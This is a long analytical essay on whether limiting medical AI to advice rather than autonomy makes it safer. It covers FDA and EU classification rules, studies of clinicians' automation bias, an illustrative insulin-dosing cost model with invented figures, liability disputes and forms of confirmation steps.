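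The axes also overlap. Innolitics reports that patient-facing functions may move up the consequence axis because patients can't check the output. But being unable to check makes an overdose more likely, not more severe, and by Lenz's comparison that belongs on the activity axis.

The table places two versions of the insulin adviser on each scale, assuming that a wrong dose would have a severe consequence. The FDA's framework is for generative AI, so its row applies it by analogy.

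| Scale | Advice on a screen | Pump with nobody watching |
|---|---|---|
| IEC/TR 60601-4-1 | Software monitors, generates and selects; nurse executes | Software and pump do all four |
| ISO/TS 24971-2, Annex D | Between Levels 0 and 5 | Toward the top; Level 5 if the model also keeps learning |
| IMDRF, 2014 | Drives clinical management | Treats |
| IMDRF, 2025 | Non-autonomous | Autonomous |
| FDA discussion paper | Action-directing | Fully autonomous |

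Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that the grid doesn't settle which functions are medical devices at all, how much evidence each region would require, or how the regions correspond to the FDA's existing Classes I to III.

### The independent-review test in US law

The first of those gaps matters because some advisory software is not legally a device in the United States. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software that meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

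1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

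Most AI devices on the market work with images, so criterion 1 alone is enough to classify them as devices. The head-scan software is therefore a device even if a radiologist carefully reads every scan. Software can be a device under US law without being autonomous.

Software meets Criterion 3 if it provides a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but not if it gives a specific directive. IEC/TR 60601-4-1 makes a similar distinction between generating options and selecting one. In its 2026 guidance, however, the FDA said it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion.

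The FDA's documents don't use these ideas consistently. MedTech Dive gives a score for a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke as an example of non-directive information, the lowest-risk activity in the discussion paper. Yet *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), lists such a score as failing Criterion 3 and avoiding regulation only through the enforcement policy. The two documents have different purposes, but a manufacturer can't assume that "non-directive" in one means "not a directive" in the other.

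Criterion 4 comes closest to a legal definition of advice. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by identifying the software's inputs, describing in plain language how the algorithm works and what data it is based on, and reporting how it performed in validation studies. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted values.

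In one of the guidance's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The use isn't urgent and the clinician has the training to assess the evidence, but the software is still a device because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, the independence of its training and test data, or the variables that most influenced the recommendation.

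A developer can meet these conditions with a complex model. Knowing that the model performed well on similar patients helps a clinician decide whether to use it on a ward, but is much less help in judging whether 14 units is the right dose for a particular patient. The criterion also depends mainly on whether the software makes review possible. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but it doesn't generally ask for evidence that clinicians review the output in practice.

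Software used under time pressure is less likely to meet Criterion 4, because a clinician in a hurry can't examine the basis of a recommendation. The guidance also says that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, increases in urgent situations. The enforcement policy can cover software that predicts a patient's long-term cardiovascular risk, but not software that predicts it for the next 24 hours. The FDA moved its consideration of time pressure from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 in 2026, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical".

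The on-screen insulin adviser would probably be a device. It might pass Criterion 1 if it used occasional blood tests, but not if it used readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which would count as a pattern. A single recommended dose is a directive, and its maker would struggle to argue that 14 units is appropriate and 13 is not. The FDA's list of devices includes an app that calculates a patient's mealtime insulin, partly because the app supports time-critical decisions.

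### Rule 11 and human oversight in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation gives much less weight to whether a clinician can review the advice. Rule 11 in Annex VIII classifies software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions by the harm those decisions could cause. The software is in class IIa by default, class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

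Read literally, this puts the on-screen insulin adviser in class III, since an overdose can kill. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, first issued in 2019, is more lenient because it brings in the categories of the 2014 IMDRF framework:

| Patient's condition | Informs management | Drives management | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb |
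| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |

On this table, advisory software is in class IIa or IIb, depending on how ill the patients are. An insulin pump that adjusts its own dose is in class III under Rule 22, which covers closed-loop treatment systems. EU law therefore distinguishes advisory software from the autonomous pump, but how sharply depends on which reading of Rule 11 applies.

The class also determines whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, because those rules cover software that a notified body must assess. This includes software in class IIa or above but generally not class I software, so a manufacturer that can justify class I generally avoids both the assessment and the high-risk rules.

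Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

None of this requires a person to approve each output. For remote biometric identification, the same article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU's legislators could have required similar case-by-case review for medical devices, but didn't. An autonomous pump could comply if a competent person could monitor it and stop it in time. This arrangement corresponds to IMDRF's supervised category.

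The Digital Omnibus left Article 14 in place for medical devices but delayed it until 2028 along with the other high-risk requirements. When the Commission decides which of those requirements the MDR already covers, it will probably find Article 14 harder to set aside than the Act's risk-management article, because the MDR has no general requirement for human oversight. The MDR's rules on use errors and on the information given to users cover only part of what Article 14 requires.

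### Counting devices by autonomy

*How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (Lyell, Coiera and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known count, though it is now old. It covers 49 machine-learning devices that the FDA had authorised by February 2020 for use by clinicians. It classes 23 as assistive, meaning the clinician made the important decisions. Another 12 produced information autonomously, such as a measurement of how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. The remaining 14 made a decision about a task, for example by moving suspected strokes up the reading list.

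"Autonomous" has a looser meaning here than in IMDRF's scale. When software measures the heart on its own, a cardiologist still decides how to use the measurement, so most of the 12 information devices would count as advisory under IMDRF's stricter definition. Combining the two groups to report that 26 of 49 devices were autonomous would be misleading.

Later counts include far more devices, but Singh and colleagues grouped them by what the AI does, and Mesko by medical specialty. Neither grouping shows who makes the final decision, and the FDA's public list has no field for autonomy. The current share of autonomous devices is therefore unclear, and proportions from 49 early products are a poor guide to it.

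### Cases on the boundary

Some software reorders a radiologist's worklist without notifying the radiologist. The radiologist still reads every scan eventually, but the new order takes effect without anyone's approval. Prioritisation is therefore an autonomous function, even though the software plays no part in the diagnosis. Suppose each scan takes five minutes to read and a scan showing a bleed is third in line, due to be opened in 10 minutes. If the software misses the bleed and moves four later arrivals ahead of that scan, the wait becomes 30 minutes. The radiologist can't correct the error without opening the scan, which the software has postponed. Labelling each reordered scan would show the radiologist that the software had intervened, but the error would still delay the scan unless someone checked the bottom of the list.

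Software that drafts a radiology report for signature is advisory, because nothing in the draft becomes the clinical finding until a radiologist signs it. The FDA's guidance distinguishes software that summarises findings the radiologist has already made, which can fall under the enforcement policy, from software that analyses the image to produce the findings, which remains a regulated device. The distinction also makes sense for safety. With the first kind, the radiologist has looked at the image before the draft exists. With the second, a radiologist could sign after reading only the text, which would show no trace of an overlooked tumour. The function would become autonomous if the system released unsigned drafts after, say, an hour, although such a setting might look like a minor change to the workflow.

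Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to raise the evening insulin dose by four units, then adds "talk to your doctor". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports the FDA's view that such a disclaimer may not make the output any less directive. Avoiding words like "recommend" may not help either, because an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal. The answer is formally advisory because the patient decides whether to inject, but the patient is also the one at risk and may have no means of judging the dose. The decision support exclusion never covers software that advises patients, however well it explains its advice.

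Conversations add another difficulty, because a chat may begin with general facts about insulin and lead to an instruction by the tenth message. According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge such a system on how a conversation is realistically likely to go. The agency also counts unnecessary escalation as a harm, so sending every worried patient to hospital isn't a safe default.

Some devices give advice that someone must follow within seconds. Automated external defibrillators, which predate modern machine learning, are a clear example. Many of them analyse the heart rhythm, tell a bystander to stand clear and wait for the bystander to press the shock button. The device is formally advisory because a person triggers the shock, but the bystander usually can't read a heart rhythm and has no time to consult anyone who can. Pressing the button is a useful check that nobody is touching the patient,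 but it doesn't confirm that the patient needs a shock. Rule 22 of the EU regulation names both these defibrillators and closed-loop systems as class III devices.

A device that gives urgent advice is advisory in practice only if the user has time to notice the output, understand it, check it against something else and act before the harm occurs. If that takes a nurse two minutes and the patient will deteriorate in one, the nurse has to follow or ignore the advice without checking it.

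### When the label doesn't match the use

Regulators mostly classify a device by its intended use. IMDRF defines this as the manufacturer's objective intent, as reflected in the specifications, instructions and other information the manufacturer provides. The manufacturer writes those documents before most users have seen the product, so "advisory" on a label describes how the manufacturer expects people to use the device.

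Actual use can differ from that expectation even when the software stays the same. A hospital may give a tool designed for specialists to generalists, who are less able to question its output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the difference between specialist and generalist users among the factors the FDA is considering. A busy ward may let one nurse approve 30 doses in a batch. IMDRF treats two identical products with different intended contexts of use as distinct devices, but using a product in a context the manufacturer never intended doesn't give it a new label.

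Hall Render advises companies to look beyond their intended-use statements to realistic outputs and interactions when they assess a product. For the insulin adviser, the record of approvals would be a good place to start. If nurses changed only 10 recommendations all month, they stopped at most 10 of the 50 dangerous overdoses, and at least 40 (80%) went through. The function would still be described as advisory, but the nurses' review would have made no difference to those overdoses. A high number of changes would be harder to interpret, because nurses who altered 500 recommendations might have altered only safe ones.

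## Whether limiting a model to advice makes it safer

Human review protects patients only as far as reviewers catch errors, so the claim that an advisory function is safer than an autonomous one rests on four premises:

1. A person sees the output before it can cause harm.
2. That person can judge the output independently of the software.
3. The person rejects enough wrong outputs without spoiling too many right ones.
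4. The benefit lost by withholding autonomy is smaller than the harm avoided.

All four conditions have to hold for the specific device and the place where it is used. They may hold on a well-staffed ward during the day but not on the same ward at night.

### Seeing the output before harm occurs

The designer has more control over this premise than the others. If the insulin software can't release a dose until a nurse approves it, the nurse always has a chance to stop it. When a chatbot talks directly to patients, nobody has that chance, because the patient reads each message as it appears.

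Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested AMIE, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a primary care appointment and suggests possible diagnoses. As a compromise, a doctor watched every conversation live and could interrupt it, according to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026). The study enrolled 114 people who didn't need emergency care, and 98 completed both the chat and the appointment. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that none of the 98 conversations needed a safety stop, but the supervisors noted one hallucination (a statement with no basis) and clarified clinical points in five cases.

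Ninety-eight conversations are too few to rule out occasional danger. If 3% of conversations needed to be stopped, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 98. Live supervision also can't keep a harmful message from the patient, because the supervisor reads it no earlier than the patient does. One clinician, for example, judged a chat somewhat harmful because its mention of lymphoma, a cancer, might have made the patient anxious.

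Review is also weak at catching omissions. A nurse can question a recommendation of 60 units, but has nothing to question when the software fails to raise a warning. Review catches an omission only if someone also examines the patient or the scan without being prompted by the software.

### Judging the output independently

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this premise in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image. To establish the product's credibility, the first 10 suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

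| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't apply directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong. A real device would probably err less often, but its errors might be harder to notice. In the insulin example, one recommendation in 200 is dangerous. A nurse who reviews 20 recommendations per shift would see a dangerous one about once every 10 shifts, after approving nearly 200 sound ones.

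Later trials tested advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Each had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. The recommendations were free of errors for one group, but the researchers planted errors in three of the six for the other group.

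The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

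Every participant in the trial had the training, so the result shows that training didn't prevent the problem, but it doesn't show whether training helped. The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the trial also doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without any advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes an experiment in which 223 healthcare professionals worked on simulated diagnoses. Correct AI advice helped them considerably, but incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below the level they reached without AI. The review also reports that junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify.

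*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separated deference to AI from mistakes that doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the physicians could see them in only about half. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden.

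The 17-point difference suggests automation bias, though it could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The 38.8% is at least as important, because it means that the physicians and the model often made the same mistake on the same difficult case independently. A reviewer who would have made the model's error unprompted is unlikely to catch it, however sceptical of AI they are.

The assistant still did more good than harm overall. Physicians who could see it included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The comparison group had no reference materials, which favours the assistant. The paper also lists the company that makes the assistant among its authors' affiliations.

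The person reviewing the software's advice is sometimes less accurate than the software. Google DeepMind tested its "AI co-clinician" on 600 questions about drugs and doses. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports that the system answered 73.3% correctly, while primary care doctors answered 61.3% correctly with reference books and 48.3% without. Checking an answer can still be easier than producing one, since a doctor who couldn't have named the right dose can look up whether the suggested dose exceeds the maximum. But that check takes time and would miss a dose that is within the limit but wrong for the patient.

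### Losing the skill to judge

Reviewers may also become worse at judging outputs as they use the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked for this at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

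Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall in adenoma detection, such as busier doctors or differences between the patients examined without AI in the two periods. The study also measured how well doctors found adenomas by themselves, which isn't quite the same as how well they would notice the AI's errors. Still, a doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone is less likely to spot one that the software misses. A manufacturer that measures reviewers' performance only at launch could therefore overestimate the protection they give a year later.

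### Rejecting wrong outputs and keeping right ones

The hypothetical insulin adviser makes 50 dangerous recommendations a month, which would harm 10 patients without review. If reviewers caught 90% of them, five would get through and harm one patient, whereas if they caught 40%, 30 would get through and harm six.

Reviewers can also make a sound recommendation worse. If they wrongly change 1% of the 9,950 sound recommendations, or about 100 a month, and 2% of those changes injure someone, they add about two injuries a month.

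| Monthly result (invented figures) | No review | Reviewers catch 90% | Reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdoses that reach patients | 50 | 5 | 30 |
| Patients harmed by overdoses | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Patients harmed by wrong changes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total harmed | 10 | 3 | 8 |

Careful review prevents seven injuries and weak review prevents two. More generally, let c be the share of dangerous recommendations that reviewers catch and w the share of sound ones that they wrongly change. Review prevents 10c injuries and causes 9,950 × w × 2% = 199w. It reduces harm only if

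10c > 199w

so w has to be less than about one twentieth of c. Reviewers who catch 40% of the overdoses do more harm than good once they wrongly change more than 2% of the sound recommendations.

Review also prevents fewer injuries when the model improves. If a new version makes only 25 dangerous recommendations a month, five patients would be harmed without review. The same nurses, working as carefully as before, would catch 40% of those recommendations and prevent two injuries, but their wrong changes would still cause two, so their review would no longer reduce the total.

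#### Early computer-aided mammography

The first large test of these two rates was in mammography. From the late 1990s, American clinics bought computer-aided detection software, which marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study.

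At those seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could have been due to chance. The radiologists made the final decision on every mark and evidently accepted too many false ones.

Lehman and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison with digital mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Radiologists read 495,818 mammograms with the software and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was lower with the software.

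Neither study was randomised, and the software was much cruder than current models. Still, they warn that a plausible design may not work in practice. By 2015 this advisory tool had been in routine use for more than a decade without a measurable benefit to detection.

#### Teams of people and AI

Clinicians can also wrongly reject good advice, which is a less familiar problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of their 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. The physicians with access gained very little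 of this advantage. Some may have rejected correct suggestions, and others may have asked the model poor questions and never received any correct suggestions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern across many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two.

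Most of those experiments had nothing to do with medicine, and all of them appeared before mid-2023. But the explanation is plausible for medicine too. Someone who is better than the model at a task can usually tell when to overrule it, while someone who is worse will often overrule it when it is right. If so, limiting a model to advice adds the most safety when the model is mediocre. Because models keep improving, a review step that was clearly right at launch may need to be justified again for each new version.

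Accuracy can mislead here because it counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who introduces many trivial errors but stops the few lethal ones lowers the team's accuracy and still makes patients safer. The insulin calculation accounts for this by using a 2% chance of injury for a wrong change and a 20% chance for an overdose.

#### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for a person and a model working together also comes from mammography. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, enrolled more than 105,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with the highest, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

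Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, including those that screening missed.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the AI-supported method was not appreciably worse, and it did. In an earlier analysis, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Unlike the radiologists in Fenton's study, those in MASAI found more cancers with no loss of specificity.

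In MASAI, the software was partly advisory and partly autonomous. A radiologist read every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman, so the software only advised on the diagnosis. But it selected which mammograms got a second reader without anyone's approval, and most of the labour saving came from this. The trial had no group in which software replaced both radiologists, so its results don't show how much the remaining reader contributed. It also used only one AI system, and its radiologists were experienced, so they might be better than most at rejecting the system's false marks.

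### The benefit lost by withholding autonomy

Even effective review takes clinicians' time, and proponents of autonomy usually point out that clinicians are in short supply. If a clinician must review every output, an advisory device can serve only as many patients as clinicians have time for. The remaining patients wait or get no care. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health division, called the widening gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply the biggest problem in healthcare, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

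Care without AI isn't safe either. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. A device that prevented even a small share of those errors could do a lot of good. Delaying its use would harm patients too, though they would be harder to identify than those the device injures.

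The insulin example can include this cost. If each review takes two minutes, 10,000 reviews take 333 hours a month, roughly the working time of two full-time nurses. Suppose that, with no extra staff, 500 patients a month get their insulin late and 1% of them come to harm. That adds five injuries to both versions with review:

| Monthly injuries (invented figures) | No review | Reviewers catch 90% | Reviewers catch 40% |
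|---|---|---|---|
| From overdoses and wrong changes | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| From late doses | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 13 |

Careful review is still worthwhile, though by a smaller margin, but weak review is now worse than no review. The hospital could remove the delay by hiring two nurses, but it would have to pay their salaries, and they would be unavailable for other patient care.

#### Microsoft's comparison with physicians

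In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that seems to strengthen the case for autonomy. The study used simulated cases to test MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a patient, order tests and challenge one another's conclusions. The system and the physicians in the study each started with a brief complaint and had to request any further information.

In a 2026 study, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*). On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had reported that an earlier version's rate on the journal's cases was more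 than four times that of physicians, compared with 2.3 times in the 2026 study.

Much of this performance came from the underlying language models. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the complex cases right, and that coordinating several agents added about four points and cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000. Coordination made no significant difference on the emergency cases. A hospital might therefore get similar results from a general-purpose model, so the question of autonomy applies to far more products than Microsoft's.

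The physicians faced harder conditions than they would at work, because they were generalists working alone on complex cases that specialists or whole teams would handle in practice. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that the simulation could generate an answer when the patient's record didn't contain one. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them. If the unreviewed cases have a similar error rate, both sides' emergency scores are less exact than they look.

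The study compared MAI-DxO with physicians but did not test physicians using it, which would be the most useful comparison for choosing between advice and autonomy. Withholding autonomy would improve accuracy if physicians who saw the system's diagnosis reached 90%, but would reduce it substantially if they reached 60%. Vaccaro's finding about stronger AI suggests that accuracy would fall, but these data are not enough to estimate by how much. The study also measured only diagnosis, not the safety of treatment. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care.

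In another simulation, Google DeepMind's co-clinician held video consultations with 10 doctors who acted as patients in 20 invented scenarios. This time, experienced physicians outperformed the system, especially at recognising critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations, The Decoder reports. Errors in those tasks are the most likely to hurt someone quickly, so a system that scores higher than doctors on average can still need a doctor for urgent cases.

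#### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing an autonomous AI system with real patients on a deliberately narrow task. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers that can be abused, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injectable drugs, which include insulin.

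Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the renewals go to a pharmacy. After that, the system can issue renewals in that class without a physician reviewing each one.

Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start because a clinician has already chosen the drug and dose. Waiting for an appointment also carries some risk if a patient runs out of blood pressure tablets. However, a renewal gives someone a chance to notice a side effect or worsening kidney function, so the system has to ask questions that would detect these problems.

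A review of 250 cases can reveal frequent errors but can miss rare ones. If a model made dangerous errors in 0.5% of renewals, the same rate as the insulin adviser, it would have a 29% chance of making none in 250 cases (0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.29). Even if no errors appeared in the first stage, the true error rate could still be about 1%. The staged approach works only if someone keeps checking a sample of renewals after physicians stop reviewing each one, and if the state can return a class of drugs to full review when problems appear.

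### Making reviewers more effective

Defenders of advisory designs can accept most of this evidence but argue that the reviewers in these studies worked under poor conditions. They propose changing when the clinician sees the output, changing what appears with it, and checking the reviewers. Requiring someone to confirm a dangerous output is a related measure, but it has its own problems.

#### An independent first reading

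The clinician records a judgement before seeing the device's recommendation. A nurse might enter 12 units and then see that the software recommends 40, which makes the conflict hard to miss. This order keeps the software from influencing the clinician's first judgement and leaves a record of how often the judgement and the recommendation differ.

Having clinicians read a case before they see the device's output doesn't ensure that they resolve disagreements correctly. Radiologists using early computer-aided mammography were supposed to read the images before looking at the software's marks, and the results were disappointing. The extra step also takes up much of the time the device was meant to save. A hospital could ask for a first reading in a random tenth of cases. This would take a tenth of the extra work, keep clinicians in practice and measure how often they disagree with the device,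 but it would protect only the patients in those cases.

#### Evidence alongside the answer

Another remedy is to show clinicians why they should or shouldn't believe an output. The evidence is mixed, partly because "explanation" covers different things. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested the model's own reasoning as an explanation. When the model's answer was biased, physicians' answers after seeing it often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them its reasoning as well didn't help. However, an unchanged answer after bad advice isn't necessarily a failure, and the estimates are extremely imprecise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly concludes from other work that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

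A warning about reliability was more effective. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial with ChatGPT-4o, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

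The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so in effect other models directed the physicians' attention. This is useful, but the improvement depends on those models detecting the error, and an error they all share would get a green light. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes naturally.

For the insulin adviser, the most helpful evidence might simply be the last three glucose readings with their times. A nurse who saw that the newest was nine hours old could measure again. The nurse can check this evidence at the bedside, whereas a fluent paragraph about why 40 units is appropriate mostly repeats the model's recommendation. The American Medical Association's delegates moved in this direction in June 2026 by adopting a policy to develop standards for how decision support tools attribute their evidence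 (Physicians Practice, 2026).

#### Monitoring the reviewers

A hospital can also measure whether review works. The share of recommendations that nurses change is a rough measure, but a low share could mean either that the nurses are inattentive or that the model is good. Airports deal with the same ambiguity by inserting artificial images of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check and recording how many they find.

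A hospital could insert known overdoses into the insulin software's recommendations in the same way. If nurses caught 40 out of 100, their true catch rate would probably be between 30% and 50%, which is enough to show that the review is weak. The software must always cancel any test dose that a nurse approves, or the test itself creates a hazard. Nurses may also object to being tested with fake recommendations, and they would probably stop cooperating if the hospital used the results to punish individuals.

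### Who is liable when review fails

Calling a device advisory has legal as well as clinical consequences, because the clinician who made the final decision is an obvious person to sue. This became disputed after the FDA asked for comments on its discussion paper about generative AI devices. The agency received more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

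*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that groups representing healthcare providers wanted the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association took a related position in 2025, supporting limits on physicians' liability for AI errors and performance problems.

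The evidence on automation bias gives the providers a good argument. If trained physicians reliably do worse when the advice is wrong, their errors are a foreseeable result of the product, and a manufacturer can't treat each doctor who follows wrong advice as an unforeseeable cause. A patient may also sue a doctor for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice.

Business groups emphasised the human reviewer's role in reducing risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, told the FDA that a device's place on the agency's consequence axis should reflect "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer". It also opposed treating devices for patients as automatically riskier than devices for clinicians.

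A manufacturer that gets a lower risk rating because a doctor will check the output is relying on that doctor as a safety component. If it then blames the doctor for missing an error, it benefits from the safeguard without taking responsibility for whether the safeguard works. The presence of a qualified reviewer is also a poor guide to how many errors will be caught, because very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment.

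If manufacturers bore all the liability, clinicians and hospitals would have less reason to review the model's recommendations carefully. The manufacturer controls the model's error rate and what the screen shows, but the hospital decides how many recommendations one nurse must approve in an hour. If a nurse misses an overdose while approving a batch of 30 doses, a fair division of liability would have to account for the model, the staffing and the nurse's conduct.

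The FDA can't settle how to divide responsibility by itself, since it regulates devices and American malpractice claims mostly fall under state law. It can decide how much credit a manufacturer gets for including a human reviewer and what evidence the manufacturer must provide in return. Responsibility is simpler to divide in one respect when the system is autonomous, because no human reviews its output before it reaches the patient. For the Utah pilot, Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI system's decisions.

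## Requiring confirmation of high-consequence outputs

A confirmation step stops the device from proceeding until a person or an independent measurement has confirmed its output. Designers usually require confirmation only for outputs that could do serious harm, so that clinicians have few to check and can check them carefully. Confirmation is a protective measure, because the device still produces dangerous outputs and the person or measurement has to catch them.

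### Forms of confirmation

| Form | Errors it can catch | Independent of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Click to proceed | Outputs that look wrong at a glance | No, unless the user looks at other evidence |
| Hard stop | Any output beyond a set limit | Yes, if a fixed rule sets the limit |
| Re-entry of the value | Misread numbers and stray clicks | No |
| Second clinician | Errors the first clinician missed | Only if the second works from the patient's record before seeing the output |
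| Independent measurement | Wrong or outdated input data | Yes, if it uses separate equipment |
| Delay that allows cancellation | Errors that someone notices in time | No |

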